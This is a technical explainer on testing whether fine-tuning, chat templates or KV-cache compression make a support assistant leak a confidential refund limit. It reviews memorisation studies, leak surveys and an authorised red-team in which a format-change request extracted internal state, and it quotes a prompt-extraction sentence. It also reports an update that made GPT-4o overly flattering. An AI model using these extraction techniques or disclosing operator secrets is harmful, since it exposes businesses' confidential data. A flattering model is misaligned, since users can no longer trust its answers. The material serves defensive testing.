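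If the classifier still worked at the end of the customer's question, a few examples of declining might restore the old behaviour. If it failed there, and a newly trained classifier did no better, the model would probably need to relearn which figure the instruction covers.

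## Leaks of information memorised during fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model may disclose the refund limit if it memorised the figure during training, even if it still follows its confidentiality instruction. The training examples could have included the figure in old chats where an employee mentioned it, internal documents, customer records or the confidential prompt itself.

Something like this happened to Anthropic in late 2025, when a user, Richard Weiss, asked Claude Opus 4.5 for its system message and received a long document about the model's character that was not in the system prompt. Weiss reported that he regenerated the reply ten times and got the same text except for one dropped parenthesis (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's Soul*, Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was based on a real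 document used in training. Unlike the retailer, which would store its limit in the model by accident, Anthropic had trained the model on that document deliberately.

### Which words the training rewards

Whether a model memorises a sentence depends partly on whether training rewards the model for writing it. The loss described earlier counts only the assistant's replies, so the model reads the system prompt and the customer's messages but doesn't have to predict them. If the software counts every token instead, the loss gains a second term:

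L_all = −Σⱼ log p(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁) − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The first sum covers the tokens *x* of the system prompt and the customer's messages, and the second covers the reply *y*. If the full prompt came before each of 3,000 chats, each pass through the data would train the model 3,000 times to write "You may approve refunds of up to 150 euros".

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that computing the loss on prompts can make a model memorise them. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), an attack that extracted users' questions from the training data stopped working once the loss excluded those questions. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that excluding the questions reduced near-verbatim leaks, but some risk remained if someone had tampered with the model before the fine-tuning.

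### A secret in both the prompt and the reply

Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) came closest to testing the refund case directly, in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. They planted canaries, which are unique made-up secrets, in several training sets, including one of customers' questions to a bank. Each of the 64 canaries in that set had a customer name and a four-digit reference code, and the reply the model was trained to give always included the code. In some training runs the customer's message also contained the code, while in others it said "[redacted]". The loss covered only the replies.

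After training, the researchers hid the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability that the model gave them. If the correct code came in place *r*, its exposure was

exposure = log₂ 10,000 − log₂ r.

Exposure is 13.29 for first place and 1 for a place halfway down the list. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, median exposure reached the maximum after 16 appearances when the message in fine-tuning said "[redacted]". When the message showed the code, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances. The model fine-tuned on messages that showed the code copied whatever code it was shown, including new ones, but had memorised hardly any.

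The difference arises because a model that can copy the code from the message already predicts the reply well, so memorising the code would barely lower the training loss. If the message doesn't contain the code, the model can predict the code only by memorising it.

This is a problem for a retailer that omits the two sentences about the limit from the system prompt during training and restores them later. If employees state the limit in the old chats, the model can't copy the figure from the prompt, so training stores it in the weights. The retailer would have to remove the figure from the replies before training.

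Keeping the limit in the training prompt may not be safe either. Each canary had its own code, so copying the code from the prompt was the only rule that worked for all of them. The retailer's limit is the same in every chat, so a model that always writes "150" would fit the chats as well as one that copies the figure from the prompt. Schwarzschild and colleagues didn't test a constant secret, or one that appears in the prompt but never in a reply.

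The order of the examples also matters, and its effect depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights. At a constant rate, redacted codes that appeared eight times in the first fifth of training had a median exposure of 3.68, while the median for codes in the last fifth reached the maximum. When the rate declined during training, the pattern reversed, with a median of 8.76 for early codes and 1.32 for late ones. A retailer that sorts its chats by date and keeps the rate constant could therefore make its newest limit the easiest to recover.

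### Personal data that no target reply contains

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studied personal data that appeared only in the model's input and not in the target answers. Depending on the dataset, the model had to sort about 30,000 synthetic financial documents into 52 types, extract medical facts from 2,553 German pathology reports, or write follow-up plans from 26,306 German hospital discharge letters.

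Most of the experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model, and a memory-saving form of LoRA. The researchers gave the model the 50 tokens that preceded a name or other personal detail in a training document and checked whether it continued with the correct detail. To do this, an attacker would need a copy of the document with the personal details removed. In a stronger version of the attack, the researchers also supplied the detail's first character.

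| Dataset and measure | Original model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Financial documents, extraction rate | 10.0% | 11.3% |
| Discharge letters, share of all personal details extracted | 0.93% | 0.60% |
| Discharge letters, names extracted with the first character given | 25 | 91 |
| Pathology reports, details matching any in the dataset | 265 | 130 |

The original model could already guess many common details, so only an increase over its score suggests memorisation. Extraction rose slightly for the financial documents and fell for the pathology reports. It also fell overall for the discharge letters, because the tuned model produced far fewer correct postcodes. Counting repeats, the number of names extracted from the letters rose from 25 to 91, but both totals contained 15 distinct names, and four other training runs produced totals of only 29 to 36.

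After fine-tuning on the discharge letters, the model gave the correct names much higher probabilities than before, even though it seldom wrote them. This is stronger evidence of memorisation, although some of the increase may come from learning how clinic letters are written rather than from remembering particular patients.

Szep and colleagues don't state whether their loss covered the input documents or only the target answers. Their finding about letter headers is still relevant to system prompts, because a system prompt repeated above every support chat is similar to a header. Names in the headers were among the most frequent in the discharge letters but irrelevant to the task, and the model memorised them only at a learning rate ten times higher.

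Following OpenAI's advice to include the prompt in every training example could therefore store the refund limit in the weights. This is an inference from experiments on other data. The risk is probably highest if the loss is computed on the prompt, and much lower if it is computed only on replies that never mention the limit.

The researchers also tested four ways to reduce memorisation:

- Differential privacy limits the influence of any single training record and adds noise. For the discharge letters, it cut the average number of names extracted with the first-character hint from 45.6 to 27.3. It would be less suitable for the refund limit, because it protects individual records and the limit may appear in thousands of them.
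- Preference training taught the model to favour text with the personal details masked. In an 8-billion-parameter model, it cut the same kind of extraction from 48 names to 3, while the task score fell from 0.739 to 0.701. In the small model, the average fell only to 31.0.
- Unlearning, which trains a finished model to give certain details a lower probability, reduced the small model's average to 29.0.
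- A penalty on personal details during fine-tuning backfired on the discharge letters. The number of names extracted without a hint rose from 1 to 2,006.

### Personal data in medical and legal chats

The evidence of memorisation is clearer when personal data appear in the assistant's replies, as the refund limit may in old chats. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) started with medical and legal questions from Reddit. They invented a profile for each user and extended the conversations with tasks that required personal data, such as editing an email to a doctor. They put the data in the assistant's replies because the loss covers only the replies.

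Their attacker knows the target's name and can see the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens, but has no access to the weights. The attack builds complete candidates, such as whole email addresses, and ranks them. These are the percentages of cases in which the correct email address was among the top 50 candidates:

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
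| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 7.88 | 15.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, legal | 6.12 | 14.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, medical | 5.45 | 13.18 |

With only five candidates, the success rate for the medical data rose from 2.54% to 4.64% in Qwen and from 3.18% to 4.55% in Gemini. Dates of birth were nearly impossible to recover from a name alone. More background helped the attacker recover some details, such as the user's city. For the medical data, fine-tuning raised the success rate for picking the right city from 50 candidates from 11.1% to 15.7% when the attacker had only the name, and from 8.0% to 22.6% when the attacker had the original conversation with the personal data removed.

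A customer in a support chat sees one reply instead of 50 ranked candidates, so these rates overstate what an ordinary conversation would reveal about another customer. But the refund limit may be easier to recover than an email address, because many of the fine-tuning chats could repeat it and it doesn't have to be matched to a particular person.

Furukawa and Oprea also replaced personal data with placeholders before training, using automatic detection software that missed nearly half of the locations. The resulting models wrote placeholders into 35.7% of the medical replies and 15.2% of the legal replies that called for personal data. If a retailer replaces every sum in its training chats with "[AMOUNT]", its assistant may offer customers a refund of "[AMOUNT]".

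### Old information that later training revives

A model may seem to have forgotten something and then recall it after more fine-tuning. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that had learned 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses and trained them on unrelated Wikipedia text until they recalled fewer of the addresses. They then asked each model for addresses and fine-tuned it on the 50 answers it gave the highest probability, whether or not they were correct. Recall of 100 target addresses rose by 6 to 21 percentage points across six models.

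Recall of the target addresses increased most in GPT-2 Medium, from 42% to 63%. When the researchers applied the same LoRA matrices to a version that had never been trained on those addresses, its score stayed at 13%, so better guessing alone does not explain the increase. Recall also rose, from 42% to 57.3%, when the training questions used other people's names and the training answers contained none of the target addresses.

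In *The Janus Interface* (2023), Chen, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten real examples and recovered nearly 70% of the email addresses they sought. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes similar fine-tuning that made ChatGPT reproduce parts of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training.

Li and colleagues designed their fine-tuning to revive private information, although they warn that routine customisation can do so too. Recall did not improve when they replaced the questions about named people with generic ones. The addresses were also partly predictable from the names, and recall stayed at 1% when random strings replaced the real addresses. Recall also barely changed in models that had undergone explicit unlearning.

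A refund limit is more like a random string than an address built from someone's name, so training on ordinary support chats may not make a model recall a limit it had forgotten. But if a retailer retrains last year's tuned model rather than the original, any information from last year's chats that remains in the weights carries over. New chats with many questions about refunds also resemble the targeted training more closely.

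### Telling a prompt leak from a weights leak

Schwarzschild and colleagues traced the source of a code by hiding it, supplying it or replacing it with another. The retailer's test with an unlikely figure, such as 163 euros, works the same way. However, the retailer should vary the figure and the confidentiality instruction separately, because deleting both at once also leaves the model with no instruction to withhold the figure.

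| Test prompt | Disclosed figure if it comes from the prompt | Disclosed figure if it comes from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 150 euros, with the instruction | 150 | 150 |
| 163 euros, with the instruction | 163 | 150 |
| No figure, with the instruction | None, or a guess | 150 |
| No figure and no instruction | None, or a guess | 150, perhaps more often |

The old limit must not appear elsewhere in the input, such as in a retrieved policy document or a tool description. The retailer should also give the original model the same prompts, because 150 is a natural guess. If, with no figure in the prompt, the original model answers "150" in 5% of conversations and the tuned model in 60%, the tuned model probably learned the figure from the chats.

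A model that never outputs "150" in these tests may still have memorised it. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) reports that placing the beginning of a training text inside a chat template substantially lowered measured memorisation in every model tested. The template inserts a marker for the assistant's turn between the beginning of the text and its continuation, so the text no longer matches the sequence the model learned. A more sensitive test of the refund assistant would reproduce an old chat, including its template and the employee's reply up to the word before the figure, and let the model continue.

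If the retailer can see the model's probabilities, it can also use them to rank every whole-euro amount from 1 to 512. The highest possible exposure is log₂ 512 = 9. If the original model ranks €150 eighth because it is a round number, the exposure is already 6. If the tuned model ranks it first, the exposure is 9, of which fine-tuning added only 3.

The result determines what the retailer needs to fix. If the figure comes from the weights, the assistant may keep offering 150 euros after the retailer lowers the limit to 100. An output filter that checks only for the new limit would miss the old one. The surest remedy is to remove the figure from the training examples and fine-tune the original model again.

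## What has been observed in deployed assistants

Many assistants disclose confidential parts of their system prompts even though the company running them never fine-tuned the model, so a company that first notices a leak after fine-tuning can't assume that fine-tuning caused it. Surveys of available models and products show how common leaks are, but they seldom compare the same assistant before and after fine-tuning.

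### Leaks from models as supplied

The broadest survey is *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, a November 2026 study from the University of Campinas in Brazil. The researchers tested 363 text models from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models through one interface. Each model's system prompt contained the same random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it, not even in a translation or a game. An AI agent, guided by a researcher, tried to persuade each model to reveal the code.

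A model counted as leaking if the exact code appeared in even one reply. By that standard, 296 models leaked (82% of the full list, or 86% of those tested), 50 did not, and the agent could not test the other 17. Of the leaking models, 116 leaked in response to the first type of request the agent tried, a single message.

Most of the models a retailer might fine-tune today leaked, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and both listed sizes of Gemma 4. GPT-4.1 also leaked. Of the 50 models that did not leak, 35 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and these were mostly recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

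The study covers the kind of instruction the retailer relies on, but it gives no leak rate per conversation. A model that reveals the code once in a thousand attempts counts the same as one that reveals it every time. Some models were also attacked more than others, because the agent stopped attacking a model once it had leaked and concentrated on the rest. The last stage of attacks took about 2,700 conversations and produced one more leak.

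For the same reason, the survey can't show how fine-tuning affects leaks, although it includes some fine-tuned models. Euryale 70B, a version of Llama 3.3 fine-tuned for role-play, leaked the code, but so did Llama 3.3 70B, and one may leak far more often than the other.

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), researchers gave eight models a secret number and asked for it in five ways, from a simple question to a demand for the whole system prompt. The models refused all 160 direct requests, although the researchers could still detect traces of the number in ordinary replies. Yet two of the eight, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, were among the models that gave the agent its code. A retailer that asked the original model a few direct questions and then tested the tuned one more thoroughly could wrongly blame training for a leak that the original model would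 also have shown under the same testing.

### Assistants that people configured with a prompt

Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up by writing instructions and, optionally, adding files and tools, without changing the model's weights. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) collected 14,904 of them and used software to send prewritten attacks, including one that asked for the hidden instructions. They report in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* that 92.20% leaked their system prompts.

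That percentage does not cover the whole collection. The counts for the nine GPT categories add up to 4,318 leaks among about 4,648 GPTs, or 92.90%, the figure in the body of the paper. Rates by category ranged from 88.54% for image generation to 95.31% for programming. An earlier survey by Zhang and colleagues, which the paper cites, retrieved the configurations of over 7,000 GPTs and found nearly 90% vulnerable.

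These figures show that leaks are widespread, but they don't measure how often models disobey a confidentiality instruction. Ogundoyin and colleagues don't report how many creators had asked for secrecy, and a GPT that recites its instructions isn't disobeying them if they don't forbid it. The GPTs are also old, dating from November 2023 to January 2024. The researchers recorded their popularity in February 2025.

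Ogundoyin and colleagues also tried the same attack on eight of OpenAI's own models, and none leaked. They conclude that customisation makes a model more vulnerable. But an uncustomised model has no creator's instructions to give away, so the two tests measure different things.

Their comparison among custom GPTs is more informative. They took the 21 GPTs that had resisted all seven kinds of attack and the 114 that had resisted none, and asked each which model it ran on. Eleven of the resistant GPTs declined to answer, but all the others in both groups named GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. Models are unreliable at reporting their own version, but if these answers are right, the difference in resistance came from how the creators had configured the GPTs, and a company could likewise cause its assistant to leak just by editing the prompt.

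*When GPT Spills the Tea* (2025) traces how files that creators upload to custom GPTs can leak through the platform's metadata and data flows, independently of the model's replies.

### A support assistant that refused direct questions

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes an authorised attack by the security company Quarkslab on a support assistant much like the retailer's. The assistant was in the pre-production (test) environment of one of Quarkslab's customers. The first 129 attempts all asked the assistant to talk about itself, and all of them failed. The testers then asked for a different output format instead, and the assistant began to disclose its internal state, including calls to other software, the results of its safety classifier and internal procedures written for support staff.

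The system prompt itself never leaked in more than 200 attempts. If the retailer's refund limit appeared only there, this attack might not have revealed it. But companies often store the same figure in several places, such as a policy document the assistant looks up or the settings of a refund tool. A confidentiality instruction that works in conversation may not protect those copies.

The case also suggests that an update could cause a leak even if the model is no worse at keeping information confidential. A company might change its assistant's output format so that other software can read the replies, and expose fields that prose answers used to leave out. Quarkslab did not know which model its customer used, so El Yadini demonstrated the weakness on a simplified copy of the assistant built with GPT-4.1 mini. The account therefore can't show whether fine-tuning contributed to the weakness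 in the customer's assistant.

### No public incident with an established cause

No published incident appears to show that fine-tuning or a model update made a deployed assistant disclose its system prompt. In the nearest case, Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a training document, but it did so because it had memorised the text, not because it failed to obey a confidentiality instruction.

Developers' forums contain some anecdotal evidence of disclosure. In a 2025 thread on OpenAI's forum, *Inconsistent Fine-Tune Behavior*, a developer complained that a fine-tuned GPT-4o model stopped behaving as trained when he used a different API. Another developer replied that OpenAI inserts its own system message before the customer's, and posted an apparent example of a fine-tuned model disclosing that hidden message.

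The example is weak evidence that fine-tuning caused the disclosure, because the same developer also posted a longer hidden message, about image safety rules, which he attributed to a model without fine-tuning. Nothing in the thread shows that OpenAI had told either model to keep the text secret. No one at OpenAI confirmed the wording, and a model could have partly made it up.

Companies have little reason to publish such incidents, because doing so would draw attention to the leaked secret. They may also never learn of a leak, such as a customer finding out their refund limit. Incident databases also focus mainly on harm. *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, classes one report about the chatbot's leaked prompts as a hazard because the report described no direct harm. The entry covers what the prompts might lead Grok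 to do, not why they leaked.

Even a company that wants to find the cause of a leak may be unable to prove it. Suppose the original model leaked in 1% of conversations about refunds, and the retailer checked 50 such conversations before the update. The chance of seeing no leak was 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If a leak then turns up in the first conversations after the update, the leak rate may not have changed.

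To find the cause, the retailer would have to run the original and tuned models under otherwise identical conditions, as the laboratory experiments did. It cannot do this once the provider withdraws the original, as OpenAI will do with several models in January 2027. The retailer would also need to know everything else that changed, including parts of the service that only the provider controls.

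Model developers are better placed to investigate. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and it released the update after good test results even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It was then able to withdraw the update and examine what had gone wrong. A similar account of a confidentiality failure would be valuable evidence, but only someone with access to the model from before and after the update could provide it.

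### Other changes that arrive with a tuned model

A company that launches a fine-tuned model often changes other things at the same time. For example, it may move the model to software that applies a different chat template. Raschka's *Why prompt templates matter* lists ignoring the system message as a typical symptom of using different templates in training and deployment. According to *Troubleshooting Inference*, a guide by the fine-tuning software maker Unsloth, a wrong template is the most common reason a model that works in Unsloth gives poor results elsewhere.

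The retailer might not notice that the chat template had changed. In *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a forum post about the program Ollama, a user reports that a version of Gemma 4 came with a much simpler template than the one on the model's web page. The simpler template still had a place for the system prompt, so the post doesn't show that any instruction went missing.

The programming interface (API) can also affect how a fine-tuned model behaves. *OpenAI Responses API changes models' behavior* describes a model fine-tuned to write ungrammatically. It made grammatical errors in almost 90% of its answers through OpenAI's older Chat Completions API, but in only 10% through the newer Responses API. The researchers suspect that the two APIs mark up the conversation differently and that the model had learned to associate the errors with the older API's markup. Their other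 fine-tuned models answered some prompts differently depending on the API, but showed no clear overall difference.

Nobody measured leaks in that comparison. But if leaks followed the same pattern as the grammatical errors, the retailer could test its tuned assistant through one interface, find no leaks, and then see it leak through the other. The training and the interface would both be causes, since the leak would require both.

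An interface can also drop the system prompt. According to OpenAI's documentation, earlier instructions do not carry over when a developer continues a conversation through the Responses API by referring to the previous reply, so the developer has to send them again. In the forum thread *Using Reusable Prompts with Managing Conversation State via previous_response_id*, a user describes instructions that seemed to disappear after the first step.

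If the whole system prompt disappears from the model's input, the refund limit does too, so the model can disclose the limit only if it gets the figure from another source. For example, the assistant might retrieve the refund policy in the second turn, when the instruction to keep the limit secret is no longer in its input.

Some companies shorten the system prompt for a tuned model to save money on tokens, because they expect the model to have learned the instructions. In *Fine tuning*, another OpenAI forum thread, one participant says that training builds the instructions into the model, but two others found that their models behaved as trained only when the system prompt was present. A retailer that cut the rules from its prompt but kept the facts could remove "Do not reveal this limit" and leave the limit in place. The leak would begin the day the tuned model went live, and the shorter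 prompt alone would be enough to explain it.

### Compression of the stored context

Companies can also cause leaks when they try to make a model faster. As a model reads its input, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and stores them in the KV cache. To produce the next token, the model compares a new list, the query *q*, with each stored key and gives the token at position *i* the weight

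wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d),

where *d* is the length of each list. It then adds up the stored values in proportion to these weights. A long conversation fills a lot of memory, so some systems compress the cache by deleting entries. A deleted entry gets no weight, although later tokens may still carry some of its influence if the model processed them before the deletion.

Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested five methods of choosing which KV cache entries to delete, using Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each system prompt began with an instruction not to disclose its details, followed by a task instruction from a modified version of the IFEval benchmark. Without changing the models' weights, the researchers compressed only the system prompt's entries, then asked the model either to do the task or to repeat its instructions.

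The researchers measured leakage with ROUGE-L recall, which is the largest fraction of the instruction's words that appear in the reply in the same order. If the protected text is "You may approve refunds of up to 150 euros" and the reply is "I may approve refunds up to 150 euros", seven of the nine words match, for a score of 0.78. "A hundred and fifty is fine" would score zero, so the measure misses some leaks that are reworded. As a check, they also had another language model judge the replies from Llama.

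Leakage was low under light compression and rose sharply as compression increased, while the models still did their tasks well. Under extreme compression, leakage fell again because the models had lost the text they were supposed to protect.

To see why, suppose a prompt has 40 tokens of confidentiality instruction followed by 60 tokens of refund rules. StreamingLLM, one of the five methods, keeps the first four tokens and as many of the latest ones as fit.

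| Entries deleted | Confidentiality instruction kept | Refund rules kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | 10% | 77% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |

In the third row, the model retains most of the refund rules but little of the instruction to keep them secret. When Chen and colleagues put the confidentiality instruction last, the models became worse at their tasks instead, although the size of the effect depended on the model and the method. In the retailer's prompt, the confidentiality instruction directly follows the limit, so the outcome would depend on how much other text came after it.

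Making each method delete the same share of both instructions reduced the problem. The researchers scored the change by averaging the gain in task accuracy and the fall in leakage. When the system deleted between 40% and 70% of the entries, StreamingLLM's score improved by 0.22 for Llama and 0.18 for Qwen. If accuracy had stayed the same, an improvement of 0.22 would mean that leakage fell by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other four methods improved by less than 0.05.

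In these experiments, the models leaked substantially with prompts of 3,000 to 4,000 words even before the researchers deleted anything, so compression was not the only cause. The users asked for the instructions outright, so the results don't show how often a compressed model would mention a refund limit while settling a complaint.

Still, cache compression can cause an assistant to leak confidential information while otherwise doing its job, a pattern that would lead a retailer to blame fine-tuning. A retailer that runs an open-weight model itself can turn compression off and see whether the leaks stop. One that rents its model through an API may have no way of knowing whether the provider compresses the cache.

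## How to test that confidentiality survives fine-tuning

Cache compression, a new chat template or a shortened prompt can also cause leaks, so a test of fine-tuning has to change only the weights. The retailer can ask the original and tuned models the same questions, with the same system prompt and secret, and count the conversations in which each model reveals the secret.

### The procedure

1. Write down what counts as a leak. For the refund limit, it could be any reply from which a customer could work out the figure. Admitting that a limit exists would be acceptable.
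2. Plant the canaries. In each test conversation, replace the real limit with a random whole number from 101 to 499 that isn't a multiple of five. This leaves 320 figures, too many for lucky guesses to matter much. Add a long made-up reference code to the same confidential passage. The code makes recitation of the prompt easy to detect, while the figure is what a customer would want.
3. Freeze everything else: the full system prompt as deployed, the chat template, the sampling settings, the programming interface, the tools, any retrieved documents and the reasoning setting. Record the version of each.
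4. Write the probes before looking at any replies from the tuned model.
5. Run every probe on both models, with the same canaries on both sides.
6. Fine-tune at least three times on the same data with different random seeds, and test each result.
7. Score the replies without knowing which model wrote them.
8. Repeat the test after every retraining, and after any change to the prompt or the software.

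If the retailer has also shortened its prompt for the tuned model, it should test the original model with the short prompt as well as freezing the prompt. A leak that appears in the original model was not caused by the new weights.

Tuned models that differ only in their seed can behave quite differently, as Cao and colleagues found for refusals, so the retailer should test the exact weights it plans to release. If it picks the best of three models, it should test that one again with new probes, because the lowest leak count is partly due to luck.

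The test also needs checking. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses two checks borrowed from laboratory practice. The first compares two sets of replies from the original model, which should differ only by chance. The second introduces a change of known strength to see whether the test detects it. The retailer can do this by deleting the confidentiality instruction from the original model's prompt. If leaks don't rise, the probes are too weak to show much about the tuned model.

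Kaplan's experiments also show why the reasoning setting belongs on the list of settings to freeze. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice. The same models gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew when reasoning was off. He measured self-interest and compliance with harmful requests, not confidentiality, but a retailer that might later turn reasoning off to save money should test both settings.

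Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how much replies vary, would make the results less noisy, but the retailer would no longer be testing the assistant as its customers use it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise.

### Five kinds of conversation

The probes should cover at least five kinds of conversation:

| Kind | What the customer does |
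|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Complains, haggles or asks what the shop can offer, with no interest in hidden instructions |
| Direct requests | Asks for the refund limit, or for the assistant's instructions |
| Indirect requests | Seeks the same information through another task, such as a summary, a translation or a story |
| Changed output format | Asks for the answer as a table, a form or structured data |
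| Long conversations | Returns to the subject after many turns, or gathers small hints along the way |

The tester should spend most of the effort on the ordinary questions, since most customers will ask nothing else. Real complaints from the retailer's logs are a good source if they weren't in the training data. The tester should keep the canary figure out of the customer's messages and the order details. If an order costs 163 euros, the assistant could mention 163 without leaking the confidential figure.

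Changed formats deserve their own group because they got information out of the support assistant that Quarkslab attacked when direct questions had failed.

To test long conversations, the retailer can copy a design from RealGuardrails, a benchmark that Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*. Its 504 "distractor" cases put 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task before the final message, to test whether the model still follows its system prompt. Half of the cases spread the examples over several turns, and the rest put them in one message. The retailer could use 20 turns about parcels and sizes, followed by a question about refunds. The scorer has to read the whole conversation, because a customer can combine "more than 160" in one reply with "less than 165" in another to narrow down a confidential number.

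Long conversations are also harder to pair. A fixed script for the customer is better for comparing the models because both get identical messages, but a scripted message may make no sense after an unexpected reply. Another language model playing the customer would respond sensibly and give a better idea of what will happen in service, but the two conversations would then diverge.

A determined attacker adapts each message to the last reply, which a fixed list of probes cannot do. The retailer can have someone attack both models this way, with the same number of attempts for each, and report the results separately. Nayan and colleagues, who tested their defence against adaptive attacks, caution that lower measured leakage does not establish confidentiality.

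The wording of the confidentiality instruction also affects the results. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* compared five wordings and found that the choice of wording changed how much of a secret number leaked into ordinary replies, though the size of the effect varied widely between models. The retailer should therefore test the exact sentence it uses.

### Deciding whether a reply leaked

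A search for the canary is cheap and gives the same result every time. Many studies instead use ROUGE-L recall, the word-overlap measure from the cache-compression experiments. Both can go wrong with a secret as short as a refund limit. Suppose the prompt contains the 12-word sentence "You may approve refunds of up to 163 euros without a supervisor":

| Reply | Contains "163" | ROUGE-L recall | Reveals the limit |
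|---|---|---|---|
| "It's 163." | Yes | 0.08 | Yes |
| "A hundred and sixty-three, and that's my ceiling." | No | 0.08 | Yes |
| "I may approve refunds of up to a certain amount without a supervisor." | No | 0.75 | No |
| "Your parcel left depot 163 this morning." | Yes | 0.08 | No |

ROUGE-L gives by far its highest score to a reply that doesn't state the limit, and it scores the two real leaks no higher than the remark about the depot. It suits a long prompt whose wording is the secret, because each word is then part of what must be protected, but in the refund sentence 11 of the 12 words are harmless.

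Text overlap can mislead even for long prompts. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to consult a user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. A version that tells the agent to refuse each of these steps scores 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, while a reworded version that keeps the meaning scores only 27.

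A semantic judge is a language model that reads the secret and the conversation and decides whether a customer could work out the limit. It can recognise "a hundred and sixty-three" and disregard the depot number. Mu and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether replies obeyed system prompts. For each prompt, they gave it marking instructions that listed the rules to check, and it agreed with their labels on 94% of 134 replies.

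That is good agreement for a benchmark on which models often fail, but it may not be enough for rare leaks. If ℓ is the true leak rate, *s* the share of leaks that the judge catches and *f* the share of clean replies that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

r = sℓ + f(1 − ℓ).

With ℓ = 0.4%, *s* = 90% and *f* = 1%, the measured rate is about 1.4%, and nearly three quarters of the flags are false alarms. A person should therefore read every flagged reply, which is feasible when there are only a few dozen, and a random sample of the others to find missed leaks. The canary search catches figures that the judge overlooks, the judge catches rewordings that the search misses, and a person settles the disagreements.

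None of these methods detects a secret that influences a reply without appearing in it. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) found that secrets could leave statistical traces in unrelated output even when the model copied them exactly in only 2–4% of cases. The retailer can reasonably skip testing for these traces because a customer who wants a bigger refund is unlikely to look for them, but a bank guarding a cryptographic key could not.

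### Measuring the risk before the reply

Some methods look at the model's probabilities instead of its replies. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, developed one called LeakGauge. It adds a short sentence to the end of the input, such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt", and records how probable the model finds each token of it. The model computes these probabilities in the prefill stage, when it processes the input before writing anything. For an added sentence of *T* tokens, *z*₁ to *z*_T, after an input *x*, the method collects

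vₜ = log P(zₜ | x, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁), for t = 1 to T,

and a very small neural network turns these *T* numbers into a score from 0 to 1. The idea is that a request to disclose the prompt makes the added sentence a more natural continuation, even if the model would go on to refuse.

The researchers trained and tested it on 11 open models with 8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, using 83 attack templates and 212 system prompts. They measured accuracy as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless message, so guessing would give 0.5. They report 0.944 to 0.996 on attacks that the network had not seen in training, and 0.944 to 0.991 when the system prompts were new too. A version that used the opening words of the secret text instead of the general sentence did worse, at 0.813 to 0.962.

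In another test on Llama 3.1 8B, with attacks from a separate collection, LeakGauge detected 96.3% of attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless messages. It took about 10 milliseconds per message, compared with more than two seconds for a language model used as a judge.

LeakGauge's results are strong, but it estimates whether the incoming message is an attack, not whether the reply leaked, so it can't replace scoring the replies. Its attack examples were attempts to extract the prompt, and its harmless examples were general-knowledge questions paired with system prompts. A customer who asks "What's the most you can do for me?" is not making an attack, so a low score would be correct even if the assistant then revealed the limit.

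The scores of an original and a tuned model are not directly comparable either. Fine-tuning shifts the probabilities that the method uses, and when Zhang, Dong and colleagues applied a network trained on one model to another from the same family, the AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.97. The retailer would need to retrain the network for each tuned model. It would also need the probabilities of the input tokens, which are easy to get when running an open-weight model but which a hosted service may not provide.

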